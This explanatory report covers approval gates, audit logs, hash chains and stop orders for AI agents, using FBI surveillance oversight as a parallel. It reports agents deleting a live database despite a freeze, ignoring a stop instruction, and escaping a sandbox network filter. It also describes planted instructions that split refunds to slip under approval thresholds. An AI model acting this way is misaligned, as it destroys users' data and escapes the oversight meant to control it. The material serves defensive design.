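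Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval, and uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. They describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, along with demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused any. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved irreversible damage.

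The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't show that skipping approval adds little risk, because the two figures cover different products and periods, and people may be less willing to report an accident publicly when they had turned off the safeguards themselves. Measuring the risk would require the number of accidents per session in each mode, for similar kinds of work.

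### Is the user or the design at fault?

The researchers found that the design of the agent software was a cause in 218 of the 290 reports, the AI model's mistakes in 168, and the user's review in 105. Many reports involved more than one cause. The researchers built a file system to fix the design problems they identified, which may have influenced how they sorted the causes.

Not all of the 105 reports involving the user's review are the user's fault. By the study's counts, 25 involved an uninformative prompt and no automatic approval. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a long script and included an option to stop asking about "sed -i", a command that can rewrite many other files.

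Automatic approval is harder to excuse, because the user chose it. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its file-deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a good reason to allow some deletions, but the permission outlasted the task. A designer could have prevented this by making the permission expire when the cleanup was done, or by limiting it to a list of duplicates the user had seen.

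A reasonable way to assign blame is to ask whether the user had a narrower option that would still have let the work get done. The designer is mostly to blame if users face hundreds of prompts per session and can stop them only by turning off every check. A user who gives an agent the password to a live database and then skips all prompts to save a few minutes bears much more of the blame. The same question applies to the exigent letters. Fine blamed repeated management failures, but also found that staff could not satisfactorily explain why they had signed letters they knew to be inaccurate.

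YoloFS, the researchers' file system, sets aside an agent's file changes until the user reviews them, usually all at once at the end of the task. It still asks for the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files, because once the agent has read a password, that can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, it interrupted users less often than existing safeguards, and the agents succeeded just as often. But it covers only files, so it can't take back an email or restore a remote database.

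An agent may need an emergency exception to approval, for example to shut down a server that an attacker is using. The agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency by itself, because an attacker could plant a false report of one. The exception also works better for shutting down a server than for deleting it, because a reviewer who later disagrees can have the server turned back on.

Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who needs one of them can run the command personally or switch out of auto mode. Running it personally limits the exception to one action, whereas switching modes also removes the screening model's check on everything the agent does next.

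## Audit logs: what they record and who reads them

A reviewer can check an emergency exception only if something recorded what happened. An audit log is a record of requests, decisions and actions, kept for later review. In the database example, it might show that the agent asked to delete "orders_old" at 2:02 p.m., the engineer approved at 2:06, and the command ran four seconds later.

Logs can help reviewers find misuse. An FBI employee once labeled a search about an American as a search about a foreigner so they could read the results without writing down a reason. The system had logged the search and its label, so a reviewer could compare the two.

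Audit logs also help reconstruct accidents, which requires details that people forget. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, auditors often ask FBI staff about searches from weeks or months earlier, and staff who didn't have to write down a reason may not remember it.

A log can also deter people, but only if they expect someone to read it.

Reading an audit log limits the damage only when the harm is still going on, because a log can't take back an email or restore a deleted table. If an agent pays a fake supplier $500 every day, a company whose manager checks the log daily loses $500 or $1,000, while one whose manager checks monthly may lose $15,000.

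### The participants filter

The law requires the FBI to log each search term that identifies an American, along with the date, the person who ran the search and the written reason for it. For an unknown period up to early 2025, a feature of the FBI's main search system let staff bypass these requirements.

For example, an analyst reading the messages of a foreign arms dealer under lawful government surveillance could use the "participants filter" to list everyone who had corresponded with him, then pick one name to see only that person's messages. If that person was American, the result was much like that of a U.S. person query, which has needed a lawyer's approval since April 2024. But the system treated the filter as a way to sort results the analyst already had. It required no approval or reason and didn't record the filter's use.

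The Justice Department lawyers who review the FBI's searches have no access to the system and work from logs the FBI sends them every week. They could not have found the participants filter in those logs, because it left no entries. But they sometimes watch FBI staff use the system during inspections and training, and have discovered several problem features over the years. They learned of the filter in about August 2024 and notified the surveillance court.

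After studying how the filter worked, the lawyers concluded that using it counted as a query. They couldn't determine which past uses had broken the rules, because the system had no data on them. They estimated that "most, but not necessarily all" uses would have met the legal standard if the original search did, since the filter only narrowed that search. Uses that concerned Americans had probably broken the rules on approval, written reasons and records. The lawyers found no sign that anyone had used the filter to look up a politician or journalist, but without records, this is only weak evidence that nobody did.

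The argument from narrowing is also weaker than it looks. An analyst may have good reason to read the arms dealer's messages but none to single out the dealer's American dentist. The filter removed the need to scroll through thousands of messages to find the dentist's, and that effort may have been the dentist's main protection.

The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025. It then rebuilt the system to record each use as a query and to show the usual prompts. The Justice Department's lawyers approved the new version, and the FBI restored the filter later that year.

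### Evasion or a narrow idea of a search

The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a fact sheet that argues for a warrant requirement, calls this evasion. It describes the filter as a way to search "under the radar" and says the FBI was systematically violating the 2024 act. It also argues against taking the reported improvement in compliance at face value, because nobody audited these searches.

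The DOJ Office of the Inspector General gives a more innocent explanation. It says the system wasn't set up to ask for approval or a reason because using the filter "had not previously been considered a query action".

No public evidence shows that anyone at the FBI intended to avoid the rules. The inspector general doesn't say when the FBI built the filter. If it existed before April 2024, the FBI can't have built it to escape an approval requirement that Congress had not yet passed. Staff could still have turned to the filter once ordinary searches needed a lawyer's approval. A jump in its use in April 2024 would be good evidence of evasion, but there is no log that would show one.

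Defenders and critics of the program agree on this. In CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026), Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, says that most of the filtered searches would apparently have been compliant but that "we don't have the data". Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, points out that the audits required by the 2024 act still rely on the FBI to log its own searches.

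Laperruque's point matters more for anyone designing an audit. The 98.6% compliance rate in the Justice Department's review, for example, doesn't cover searches the system didn't count.

Justice Department reviewers also found logged searches with the wrong label, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2025) concluded that the FBI still needed to improve the accuracy of its records.

### The ruling of March 17, 2026

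A year later, the surveillance court objected to similar tools at several agencies. It let the surveillance program continue for another year but found compliance problems with how agencies used filters to narrow their results, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026).

The New York Times gave the most specific account, reporting that the agencies had to redesign the filters and that the judge found that narrowing results to an American's messages turns a search about a foreigner into a search about an American. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* repeats these details but says it had not confirmed them. Nextgov/FCW obtained official talking points, which said that the government's "proposed approach" to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". The government had until April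 16 to appeal or correct the deficiencies, and CyberScoop reported that it planned to appeal.

The ruling makes the charge of evasion somewhat more plausible, because the FBI reportedly used a similar tool after the Justice Department decided that the participants filter performed queries. But the Brennan Center for Justice also says the department seems to have approved the later tool. The phrase "proposed approach" suggests the government had described its plan to the judge. If so, this was at least partly an open disagreement about what counts as a search.

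The public can't check this because the government has not released the ruling. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the legal deadline for publishing it passed on September 13, 2026. ODNI (2025) released the previous year's opinion on time, 178 days after the court issued it. The 2026 ruling was still secret on November 24, when EPIC, a privacy group, sued to obtain it.

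### Refusals that the FBI doesn't record

The FBI chooses to keep records of the sensitive search requests that its Deputy Director approves, but not of those he refuses. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended recording every request and its outcome.

The FBI's general counsel, Samuel Ramer, objected that only approved requests lead to searches, so a "new nonstandard method" of tracking the others would take resources without giving Americans any more privacy. The inspector general replied that the records would allow better oversight and help ensure that the FBI applied its standards consistently, and that a spreadsheet in the Deputy Director's office would be enough because there didn't seem to be many requests.

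A refused search doesn't expose anyone's messages, as the FBI says, but refusals are the most direct evidence that an approver works as a filter, and an employee can resubmit a refused request. The FBI changed Deputy Directors in early 2025. An employee whom the old one refused in January could have asked the new one in March, and the new one would have had no list of earlier refusals to check.

The missing records also make it harder to interpret a later rise in searches. Senator Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, wrote in a letter that sensitive searches more than tripled in 2025 and that the FBI has refused to explain why (Wyden, 2026). Either staff asked for more searches or the FBI refused fewer, and a spreadsheet of requests and refusals would show which. If the number of requests had stayed the same, the FBI must have refused at least two-thirds of them the year before. The former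 Deputy Director and a colleague remembered only a handful of refusals, so staff probably asked for more searches.

### A small audit office

The FBI created an Office of Internal Auditing in 2020 to check how it used its surveillance powers. By the time of the inspector general's review, the office's national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. The office had found candidates for some of these, but a federal hiring freeze began in January 2025 before they could start. The contract that supplied half the unit's staff was due to end in 2026.

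The office also lost standing. In March 2025 its staff learned that the office would become part of another division, and its head resigned the next month.

These auditors reviewed every logged U.S. person query, about 175 a week in the year after the 2024 act. Their checks on each one included whether the approver had the authority to approve it and whether the search terms matched the approved form. Justice Department lawyers were reviewing the same queries. The department's Office of the Inspector General found the auditors' work largely duplicative and advised them to review samples or cover areas that the lawyers didn't.

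With so few auditors, having some of them look for searches missing from the log would probably have been more useful than having all of them reread the same entries, even though two independent reviews can catch more errors than one.

### What an agent's log should hold

In the table below, an agent's request to delete "orders_old" illustrates the six things that a useful log entry holds.

| Part of the entry | Example | What a reader can learn |
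|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The engineer asked the agent to "remove unused tables" | Whether the agent went beyond its task |
| Exact action | The full delete command, the database and the login used | What would have changed |
| Evidence shown | "Billing system last read this table at 2 a.m." | What the approver could have known |
| Decision and its author | Refused by the engineer at 2:06 p.m. | Whom to ask about it |
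| Result | Command not run | Whether the decision took effect |
| Refusals and retries | At 2:09 the agent asked to delete the table's rows instead | Whether the agent tried another route |

The last row is easy to leave out, because a program that logs only completed actions records nothing when an approver refuses. In this example, that log would show the approved request to delete some rows, but not the request to delete the whole table that the engineer had refused three minutes earlier. Logging retries can also reveal that an approver refused three versions of a request and then gave in to the fourth.

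An audit log should attribute each decision to a named person or a named rule. Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted the authority. Recording a name doesn't settle the legal question, but it gives investigators a starting point.

A full log is itself a risk because it may copy customers' messages or passwords from the evidence. The recorder should leave out passwords, and a company may want to store sensitive evidence separately, with a fingerprint of it in the log.

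### Why the agent shouldn't write the log

At Baghuz, the task force that ordered the strike also recorded it in the log as self-defense. An agent that keeps its own log creates the same problem. It may misdescribe its actions by mistake or because it followed an attacker's hidden instructions. If it can edit the log, it can also erase entries.

A separate program should sit between the agent and its tools and copy each command to the log. The agent's login should not have permission to change the log. The program should write one entry before the action and another afterwards with the result, so that a crash in between leaves the second entry missing. If it can't write the first entry, it should hold the action.

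The recorder also has to be in the right place. Suppose it logs the commands an agent types, and the agent runs "python3 cleanup.py", a script that deletes 300 files. The log entry is accurate but doesn't mention the deletions. As with the participants filter, the designer's idea of an action is narrower than what happens. A record kept by the file system or the database would include the deletions, whichever program caused them.

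### How a hash chain exposes changes

Someone with enough access can still alter a log. A hash chain makes such changes visible. The recorder gives each entry a fingerprint, like the file fingerprints used in binding, but calculates it from both the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing one entry therefore changes the fingerprints of all later entries.

In a toy version, suppose an agent issues three refunds. Each refund's fingerprint is three times the previous fingerprint plus the refund in dollars, with only the last two digits of the total kept. The starting fingerprint is zero.

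| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 3 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2 | $900 | 3 × 40 + 900 = 1,020 | 20 |
| 3 | $25 | 3 × 20 + 25 = 85 | 85 |

Someone changes the second refund to $90 to hide a large payment. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 10 for the second entry and 55 for the third, which don't match the stored 20 and 85. The auditor would also detect a deletion of the second entry, because the last fingerprint would be 45 instead of 85.

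The forger could also recalculate and replace the stored fingerprints, leaving a consistent chain that ends in 55 instead of 85. The auditor would notice only if they had a copy of the original 85 somewhere the forger can't reach. A company can arrange this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party every few minutes. The auditor can also use the outside copy to check whether someone has cut entries off the end of the log.

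The toy function is too simple for real use. Changing $900 to $800 would leave the second fingerprint at 20, so nobody would notice the change. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are so long that nobody has found two texts with the same one.

A hash chain protects only the entries the recorder wrote. If the FBI's log had used one, the log would have passed every check while the participants filter was in use, because the searches were never logged and nobody had altered the existing entries.

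### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers must build these systems to record events automatically throughout their working life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Developers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can ask developers for access.

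These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that shortlists job applicants would normally be covered, but a coding agent that manages a company's databases usually would not.

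The act specifies what a log entry must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must at least show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The act doesn't expressly require other high-risk systems to log refusals or the evidence an approver saw, or to protect their logs with a measure such as a hash chain.

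Six months may also be too short. The FBI used exigent letters for more than three years before its inspector general exposed them, and six months of records would have covered only a small part of that period.

### Reading logs at machine volume

The FBI's auditors could read every logged U.S. person query because there were only about 175 a week. A company with 500 engineers, each running one agent that takes 400 actions a day, produces 200,000 log entries daily. At one minute per entry, reading them all would take about 417 people working eight hours a day.

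Reading a random sample takes much less time, but it is better for estimating how often agents misbehave than for catching a specific incident. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 200 entries has only an 18% chance of including a harmful one. For a 95% chance, the company needs to read about 3,000 entries, which takes 50 hours. Even a sample that size has only a 1.5% chance of including one particular disastrous deletion among the day's 200,000 actions.

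People can instead read the few entries most likely to matter, such as uses of an emergency exception, deletions on live systems and requests that closely resemble one an approver has just refused. Simple software can pick these out and also compare the log with records kept elsewhere, such as the cloud provider's list of deletions. A deletion that appears only on the provider's list means some route bypasses the recorder.

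AI models can read the rest, much as OpenAI's system already examines Codex's records after a security alert. A model reading afterwards can see what happened next, which a screening model can't. But if both are the same model, they may make the same mistakes or follow the same planted instructions.

Seeded tests work here too. A tester can insert known bad entries into a copy of the log and count how many the reader reports. The test uses a copy because fake entries in the original would leave investigators with a false record. If the reader finds only three of 20, a week with few reports is weak evidence that the log contains few bad entries.

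## Setting approval rules for AI agents

The FBI and the armed forces wrote their approval rules for people, and the rules' effect depended partly on how people respond to effort and blame. An FBI analyst who dreads a long form may decide not to run the search. A company can't count on the same form to deter an AI agent.

### How an agent differs from an official

An official who asks for approval bears much of the burden. She writes the justification, waits for the lawyer and may have to answer an auditor's questions months later. Paperwork and waiting don't burden an AI agent, so the burden falls on its user, who has to read the requests and wait longer for her results.

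At the FBI, the people who wanted to search had to ask for approval themselves, and some searches never happened because asking was tedious. With an AI agent, the tedium falls on the person answering the requests, who can often turn them off. Adding friction may therefore reduce the number of checks without reducing the number of risky actions.

A company could also limit how often an agent can ask for approval, perhaps to five requests per task. A capable agent might save its requests for the decisions that matter. But it might also bundle several actions into one request or look for a way to avoid needing approval, so the limit needs testing before anyone relies on it.

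The FBI can also punish people by taking away their access and making them retrain. A company can cut off an agent's access, and a developer can retrain the model to overstep less. These measures can fix a problem, but there is little reason to think that an agent will behave better for fear of them. Their advantage is that they reach every copy of the agent at once, whereas the FBI has to retrain its staff one by one, though a new flaw also reaches every copy at once.

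AI agents can also make far more requests. The FBI ran 7,413 U.S. person queries in 2025, or about 20 a day across the bureau. A single agent making 300 requests an hour would pass that total in about 25 hours. If each review took one minute, an hour of the agent's work would take five hours to check. Long tasks add to the risk as well as the workload. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

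Officials usually know why they are asking for approval, even if they sometimes mislead the approver, as in the Carter Page applications. An agent's explanation is harder to trust because it may omit the hidden instruction that led to the request. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has also said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Writing down reasons may have made FBI staff think before they searched, but an agent's written reasons are weak evidence of why it made a request.

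Agents are easier to control than people in some ways. FBI staff sometimes ran searches without the required approval from a lawyer, and a software gate can make such searches impossible. A company can also test an agent on thousands of fake tasks before giving it a real login, which no agency could do with a new employee.

Approval can therefore still filter agents' requests, as long as the approver sees few enough of them and gets independent evidence with each one. It may provide a better record for agents than for people, because a program can log every request without depending on anyone's memory. Having to seek approval deters agents far less than it deters people, though it may still affect the people who instruct them.

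### A person decides

People disagree more about who should do the filtering. Some think a person should approve every consequential action, and Wang and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. They argue that users' instructions are often vague and that only the user may know the missing information. A shop owner may know that a customer's $5,000 refund is part of a legal dispute, which no model could work out from the order. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead a model that checks it. And if the owner says no, that settles what she wants, whereas a model has to infer it.

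Wang and colleagues also appeal to what companies do, but that argument weakened when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

The main objection is that people are poor at reviewing agents' requests, as Anthropic's study of testers suggests. But those testers faced a stream of mostly trivial prompts, and a rule that covers only consequential actions would produce far fewer. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the best evidence display stopped about three-quarters of harmful requests. They rated their workload at 43 on a 100-point scale, compared with 27 for people who saw a conventional prompt. Most approvers could probably tolerate the extra work a few times a week, but not all day.

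In a good test, the owners of live systems would receive a few well-documented requests a week for several months, some of them deliberately bad. The case for human approval would be strong if the owners stopped most of the bad requests, but relying on their approval would be hard to justify if they did no better than Anthropic's testers.

### A screening model decides

The alternative is to let a screening model decide most cases and leave the rest to people. Such a model doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's study one did far better than the testers.

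*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use auto mode. Before Anthropic released it, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had started building a similar system, in which a small model would approve the routine 90% of actions and send sensitive ones to a person. If an agent made 300 requests an hour, a person would still have to review 30, which is too many to review carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

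The article appeared on Anthropic's own blog and covers only satisfied customers. It reports that about 10% of one Gusto team's session transcripts contained a blocked action, but not how many of those blocks were correct. These customers let the model judge routine work, but they approve the most consequential actions themselves, so their practice is closer to the first position than the headline figures suggest. Zhou checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A Gusto engineer verifies each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure, and an engineer at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

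An independent test of the current screening model on vague instructions would be the most useful evidence. Ji and colleagues ran such a test on an earlier version, which missed most of the overstepping actions. If the current version missed only 10% of them, companies would have little reason to ask people to approve ordinary actions, but if it still missed most, they would need another safeguard wherever users give vague instructions.

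### The agent's reach is limited

Others prefer to restrict what the agent can access, so that it needs few approvals. Huang and Zhou describe nested limits: a sandbox around the program, then limits on files, network access, the number of calls to outside services, and spending. These limits hold even when the approver is tired and an attacker has fooled the screening model. For example, an agent can't pay out $5,000 from an account that contains $400, even if someone approves the payment.

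Yan's experiment gives this position some support. Participants who wrote their own rules could choose "never" for a kind of action, and those rules blocked all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered. When a rule instead sent the action to the participant for approval, the participant approved it in 133 of 199 cases. However, participants chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules, perhaps because they wanted the agent to take useful actions of the same kind.

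The main drawback of limiting an agent's reach is that it also blocks useful work. An agent that can't send email, for example, can't answer customers. Limits also tend to loosen over time. Wang and colleagues point out that each time a user chooses "always allow", the agent's permissions widen, and that products have no systematic way to narrow them again. Limits can also have gaps. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent got past its sandbox's network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

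A company can test this position on its own logs by comparing the permissions its agents had last month with the ones they used. If most went unused, the company can remove those with little disruption. If the agents regularly needed the dangerous ones, tighter limits would either block useful work or barely change the number of approvals.

A company can combine all three approaches. Limiting what an agent can access makes sense as the first step because it protects against mistakes that both people and models miss. A screening model can then review ordinary actions, leaving people to review the few where a mistake would do serious harm.

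### An instruction is not a gate

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to freeze all changes. According to Wang and colleagues, investigators traced the deletion to an overly broad sandbox configuration, which gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

The user had in effect refused every change in advance, but he had told only the agent. Blocking the deletion would have required either a program between the agent and the database to enforce the freeze, or a login that worked only on a test copy of the database.

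Yan describes a similar case in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Many products let users write standing instructions in a file that the agent reads. Wang and colleagues say that relying on such a file is no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. A model can translate written instructions into rules that a program enforces, but one such system produced only 71% of the rules it should have.

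A rule is a gate if it still holds when the agent ignores it. Suppose a shop tells its agent never to refund more than $250 without asking, but gives it a login that can refund any amount. That rule is not a gate, because the agent can ignore it and send the money. The shop would have a gate if its payment system rejected every refund above $250 that lacked a valid approval. The instruction is still worth giving, because an agent that follows it will make fewer bad requests.

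### What official guidance recommends

Singapore published a non-binding framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, calls it the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Under the framework, companies first limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, then define the checkpoints where a person must approve, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. High stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and boundaries set by the user should each trigger human approval.

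According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, the framework also recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring alongside the checkpoints to counter automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes.

An international group of AI safety researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore in May 2026 and recommended relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates that it is reliable. This is sensible for frequent, low-stakes actions, but a clean record is weak evidence that an agent won't cause a rare disaster. After 1,000 actions without harm, the true rate of harmful ones could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. If one harmful action costs $50,000, that is an average loss of up to $150 per action. The record also has to cover the same kind of action, because a thousand correct $20 refunds don't show that an agent can be trusted with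 a mass email. A company should restart the count when it switches to a new model.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but when a system identifies people remotely, two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Like the logging duties, these rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they normally wouldn't cover an agent that runs an online shop.

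In the United States, the main guidance is voluntary and comes from NIST, the federal standards agency. Its general framework for managing AI risk, published in 2023 before agents were common, recommends that organizations document how people will oversee AI systems and decide who is responsible for switching them off. In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation consulted companies about agent security. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for approval, while Anthropic and Perplexity warned about approval fatigue.

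There is broad agreement on which kinds of action need human approval, but each company has to set its own dollar thresholds, for example by deciding whether a $300 refund is high stakes.

### Setting the threshold

An escalation threshold should depend on whether anyone can undo the action, how far it reaches, how much harm it could do, and what the agent has already done.

Undoing an action is often harder than it looks. Grigorev's database had automatic backups, but the command deleted those too. It is safer to treat an action as irreversible unless there is a tested way to undo it that the agent can't destroy. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show more clearly whether an action can be undone, since many practitioners consider this when deciding whether to approve it.

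Reach means who or what an action affects outside the agent's workspace. A mistake in a draft affects nobody until the agent sends it. Once the agent emails the draft to 20,000 customers, the mistake is public within minutes, and the shop can apologize but can't recall the email.

For harm, rearranging the cost test from the first section gives the smallest harm worth reviewing:

H = (c + d) / (p × q)

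Suppose one in 100 refund requests is wrong, the manager catches 80% of the wrong ones, and each review costs $2 in time and delay. The threshold is then 2 / (0.01 × 0.8), or $250. If the manager catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to about $1,470. A manager who misses that many should therefore review fewer requests, though it would be better to find out why she misses them.

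The approval gate shouldn't average considerations such as price and reversibility into a single score, because a low price would then offset the fact that an action is irreversible. It should apply whichever rule is strictest, so a $30 command that permanently deletes customer records still needs a person's approval.

Approval rules also depend on accurate labels for what each tool does. Yan tested a model that labels tools from their descriptions. When a rule banned one kind of action, the model let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to a person lowered this to 11%, but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. The tools in the test were deliberately difficult. A shop's agent may have only a dozen tools, so a person can label them all in an afternoon instead of relying on a model. The labels also need limits on amounts, because the same tool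 can issue a $20 refund or a $5,000 one.

### Small actions that add up

People can get around an approval threshold for single actions by keeping each action below it. For example, if a shop requires approval for refunds over $250, an attacker might plant an instruction that makes the agent refund $20 to each of 1,000 accounts. None of the refunds would need approval, but together they would cost the shop $20,000.

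To prevent this, the gate keeps a running total of what the agent has refunded without approval in the past 24 hours. If a new small refund would push the total over the limit, a person decides whether to approve it. A shop that normally pays out $200 a day in small refunds might set the limit at $400. The attack would then stop by the 21st refund and cost the shop at most $400.

The details of the count matter:

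- The window should move with the clock. If the total resets at midnight, an attacker can take $400 just before and another $400 just after.
- All of the shop's agents should share one total, because five agents with separate limits could pay out $2,000.
- The gate should add each refund to the total before the money goes out. Otherwise two refunds that arrive at the same moment can both fit under the limit.
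- There should be longer windows too. A limit of $400 a day still allows $12,000 in 30 days, so the shop might add a monthly limit of $7,500, a little above its usual $6,000.

A separate total for each customer would catch someone who collects $20 every day. Similar totals can cover emails sent, rows deleted and records read. Reading one order is harmless, but an agent that reads every order has compiled a list of every customer.

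Tracking totals can't catch every problem that builds up over several steps. In the earlier invoice example, the forbidden attachment was a single file, so a total would not have caught it.

### An example: rules for an online shop

Suppose the shop has 20,000 customers, and one agent reads orders, issues refunds, sends emails and tidies the database. The limits in the table are examples.

| Action | Rule | Approver | Evidence shown | Approval expires | If nobody answers | Log entry |
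|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Allow up to 200 an hour, then ask | None; support lead above the limit | Current task, number already read | After one hour | Reading pauses | Order numbers, task, rule or approver |
| Refund $20 | Allow if the customer paid and the running totals permit it; otherwise ask | None; support lead above the limits | Order, earlier refunds, running totals | After 24 hours | Refund waits | Order, amount, rule or approver, new totals |
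| Refund $5,000 | Always ask | Finance manager | Payment, proof of return, refund history, destination account | After 24 hours, or if the order changes | Deputy gets it after four hours; no refund without a yes | Request, evidence, name, decision, result |
| Email all customers | Always ask | Marketing manager | Full text and links, number of recipients, check against opt-outs | After two hours, or if the text or list changes | No email goes out | Fingerprints of text and list, name, decision, number sent |
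| Delete a table | Always ask two people | Owner and engineer | Last use, programs that depend on it, result of a backup test | After one hour, or if anything reads the table | Table stays | Exact command, evidence, both names and decisions, result |

On a typical day the agent reads 300 orders and issues ten small refunds. It proposes a large refund once a week, a mass email once a month and a table deletion once a year. If people had to approve every action, they would face about 113,000 requests a year. Under these rules they face about 65, plus any that go over a limit, which leaves time to examine each one properly.

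For the $5,000 refund, the evidence comes from the payment system and the warehouse, not from the agent's description. The destination account matters because redirecting a genuine refund is a common fraud. If the manager refuses, the agent may try to split the refund into smaller ones, which the running total for that customer should reveal. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. The manager could then choose "not this refund" or "no refunds on this order".

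Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. If the manager approves ten large refunds in a row, the software shouldn't offer to turn off approval requests for future ones.

Nobody can recall a mass email, but the shop can limit the damage from a mistake by sending the email in stages. The mail system might send the approved text to 100 customers and wait ten minutes before sending the rest. If someone notices a wrong price during the wait, 100 people will have seen it instead of 20,000. Some mass emails may be urgent, such as a warning that a product is dangerous. For these, the shop should name a second person who can approve them at night, rather than let the agent send them without approval.

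The agent's login should not have permission to delete tables. After both people approve a deletion, the gate renames the table and deletes it 30 days later. Renaming has the same immediate effect as deletion on any program that uses the table. If the billing system fails the next morning, the engineer can restore the old name in seconds. In a business with only one person, this delay could also replace the second approver, since it costs little more than the storage.

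After a month, the shop can compare the limits with its log. If legitimate refunds exceed the daily limit every afternoon, the limit is too low, and the support lead will get into the habit of clicking "yes". If daily refunds have never come near $400, the shop can lower the limit.

### Testing the rules

The shop gets only about 65 real requests a year, so it will need to plant fake harmful ones to find out whether its approvers stop them. It could add one fake bad refund a month to the 52 real refund requests the finance manager sees each year. If she refuses 10 of the 12 fakes, her true catch rate is plausibly between 55% and 95%. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish her from someone who approves nearly everything.

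These tests also give her a reason to look more closely, because almost one in five of the requests she reviews is now bad. Her catch rate would probably fall if the tests stopped, so the shop should continue them and treat the result as her performance under regular testing.

Other tests check the software. On a copy of the shop, an engineer can try the following, all of which should fail:

1. Approve a $5,000 refund, then change the destination account before the money goes out.
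2. Request 21 refunds of $20 at the same moment.
3. Turn off the approval system and request a large refund.
4. Have the agent approve its own request.

These tests need no human approver, so the engineer can run them automatically after every change to the gate, the tools or the model.

### The stop order

An approval gate stops one action at a time. The shop also needs a stop order that halts all of the agent's actions, including those people have already approved. The order can't be a chat message, because the agent may keep acting after receiving it, as the one in the researcher's inbox did.

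In the September incident at OpenAI, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first reached the outside chatbot. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. According to Stan, the training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system for stopping AI jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check.

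If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default. This is a consent rule for a whole job, since the model produces nothing without a valid permission. A fault in Control Room can therefore interrupt legitimate research, which seems acceptable for jobs that can usually resume later.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. Noticing the problem and making that decision can take much longer. The Next Web reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops unless staff clear the alert in that time.

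The shop may need to react much faster than that. If its mail system sends 100 emails a second, all 20,000 go out in 200 seconds. An owner who takes three minutes to notice a mistake and then waits 35 seconds for the halt is too late, which is another reason to pause after the first 100.

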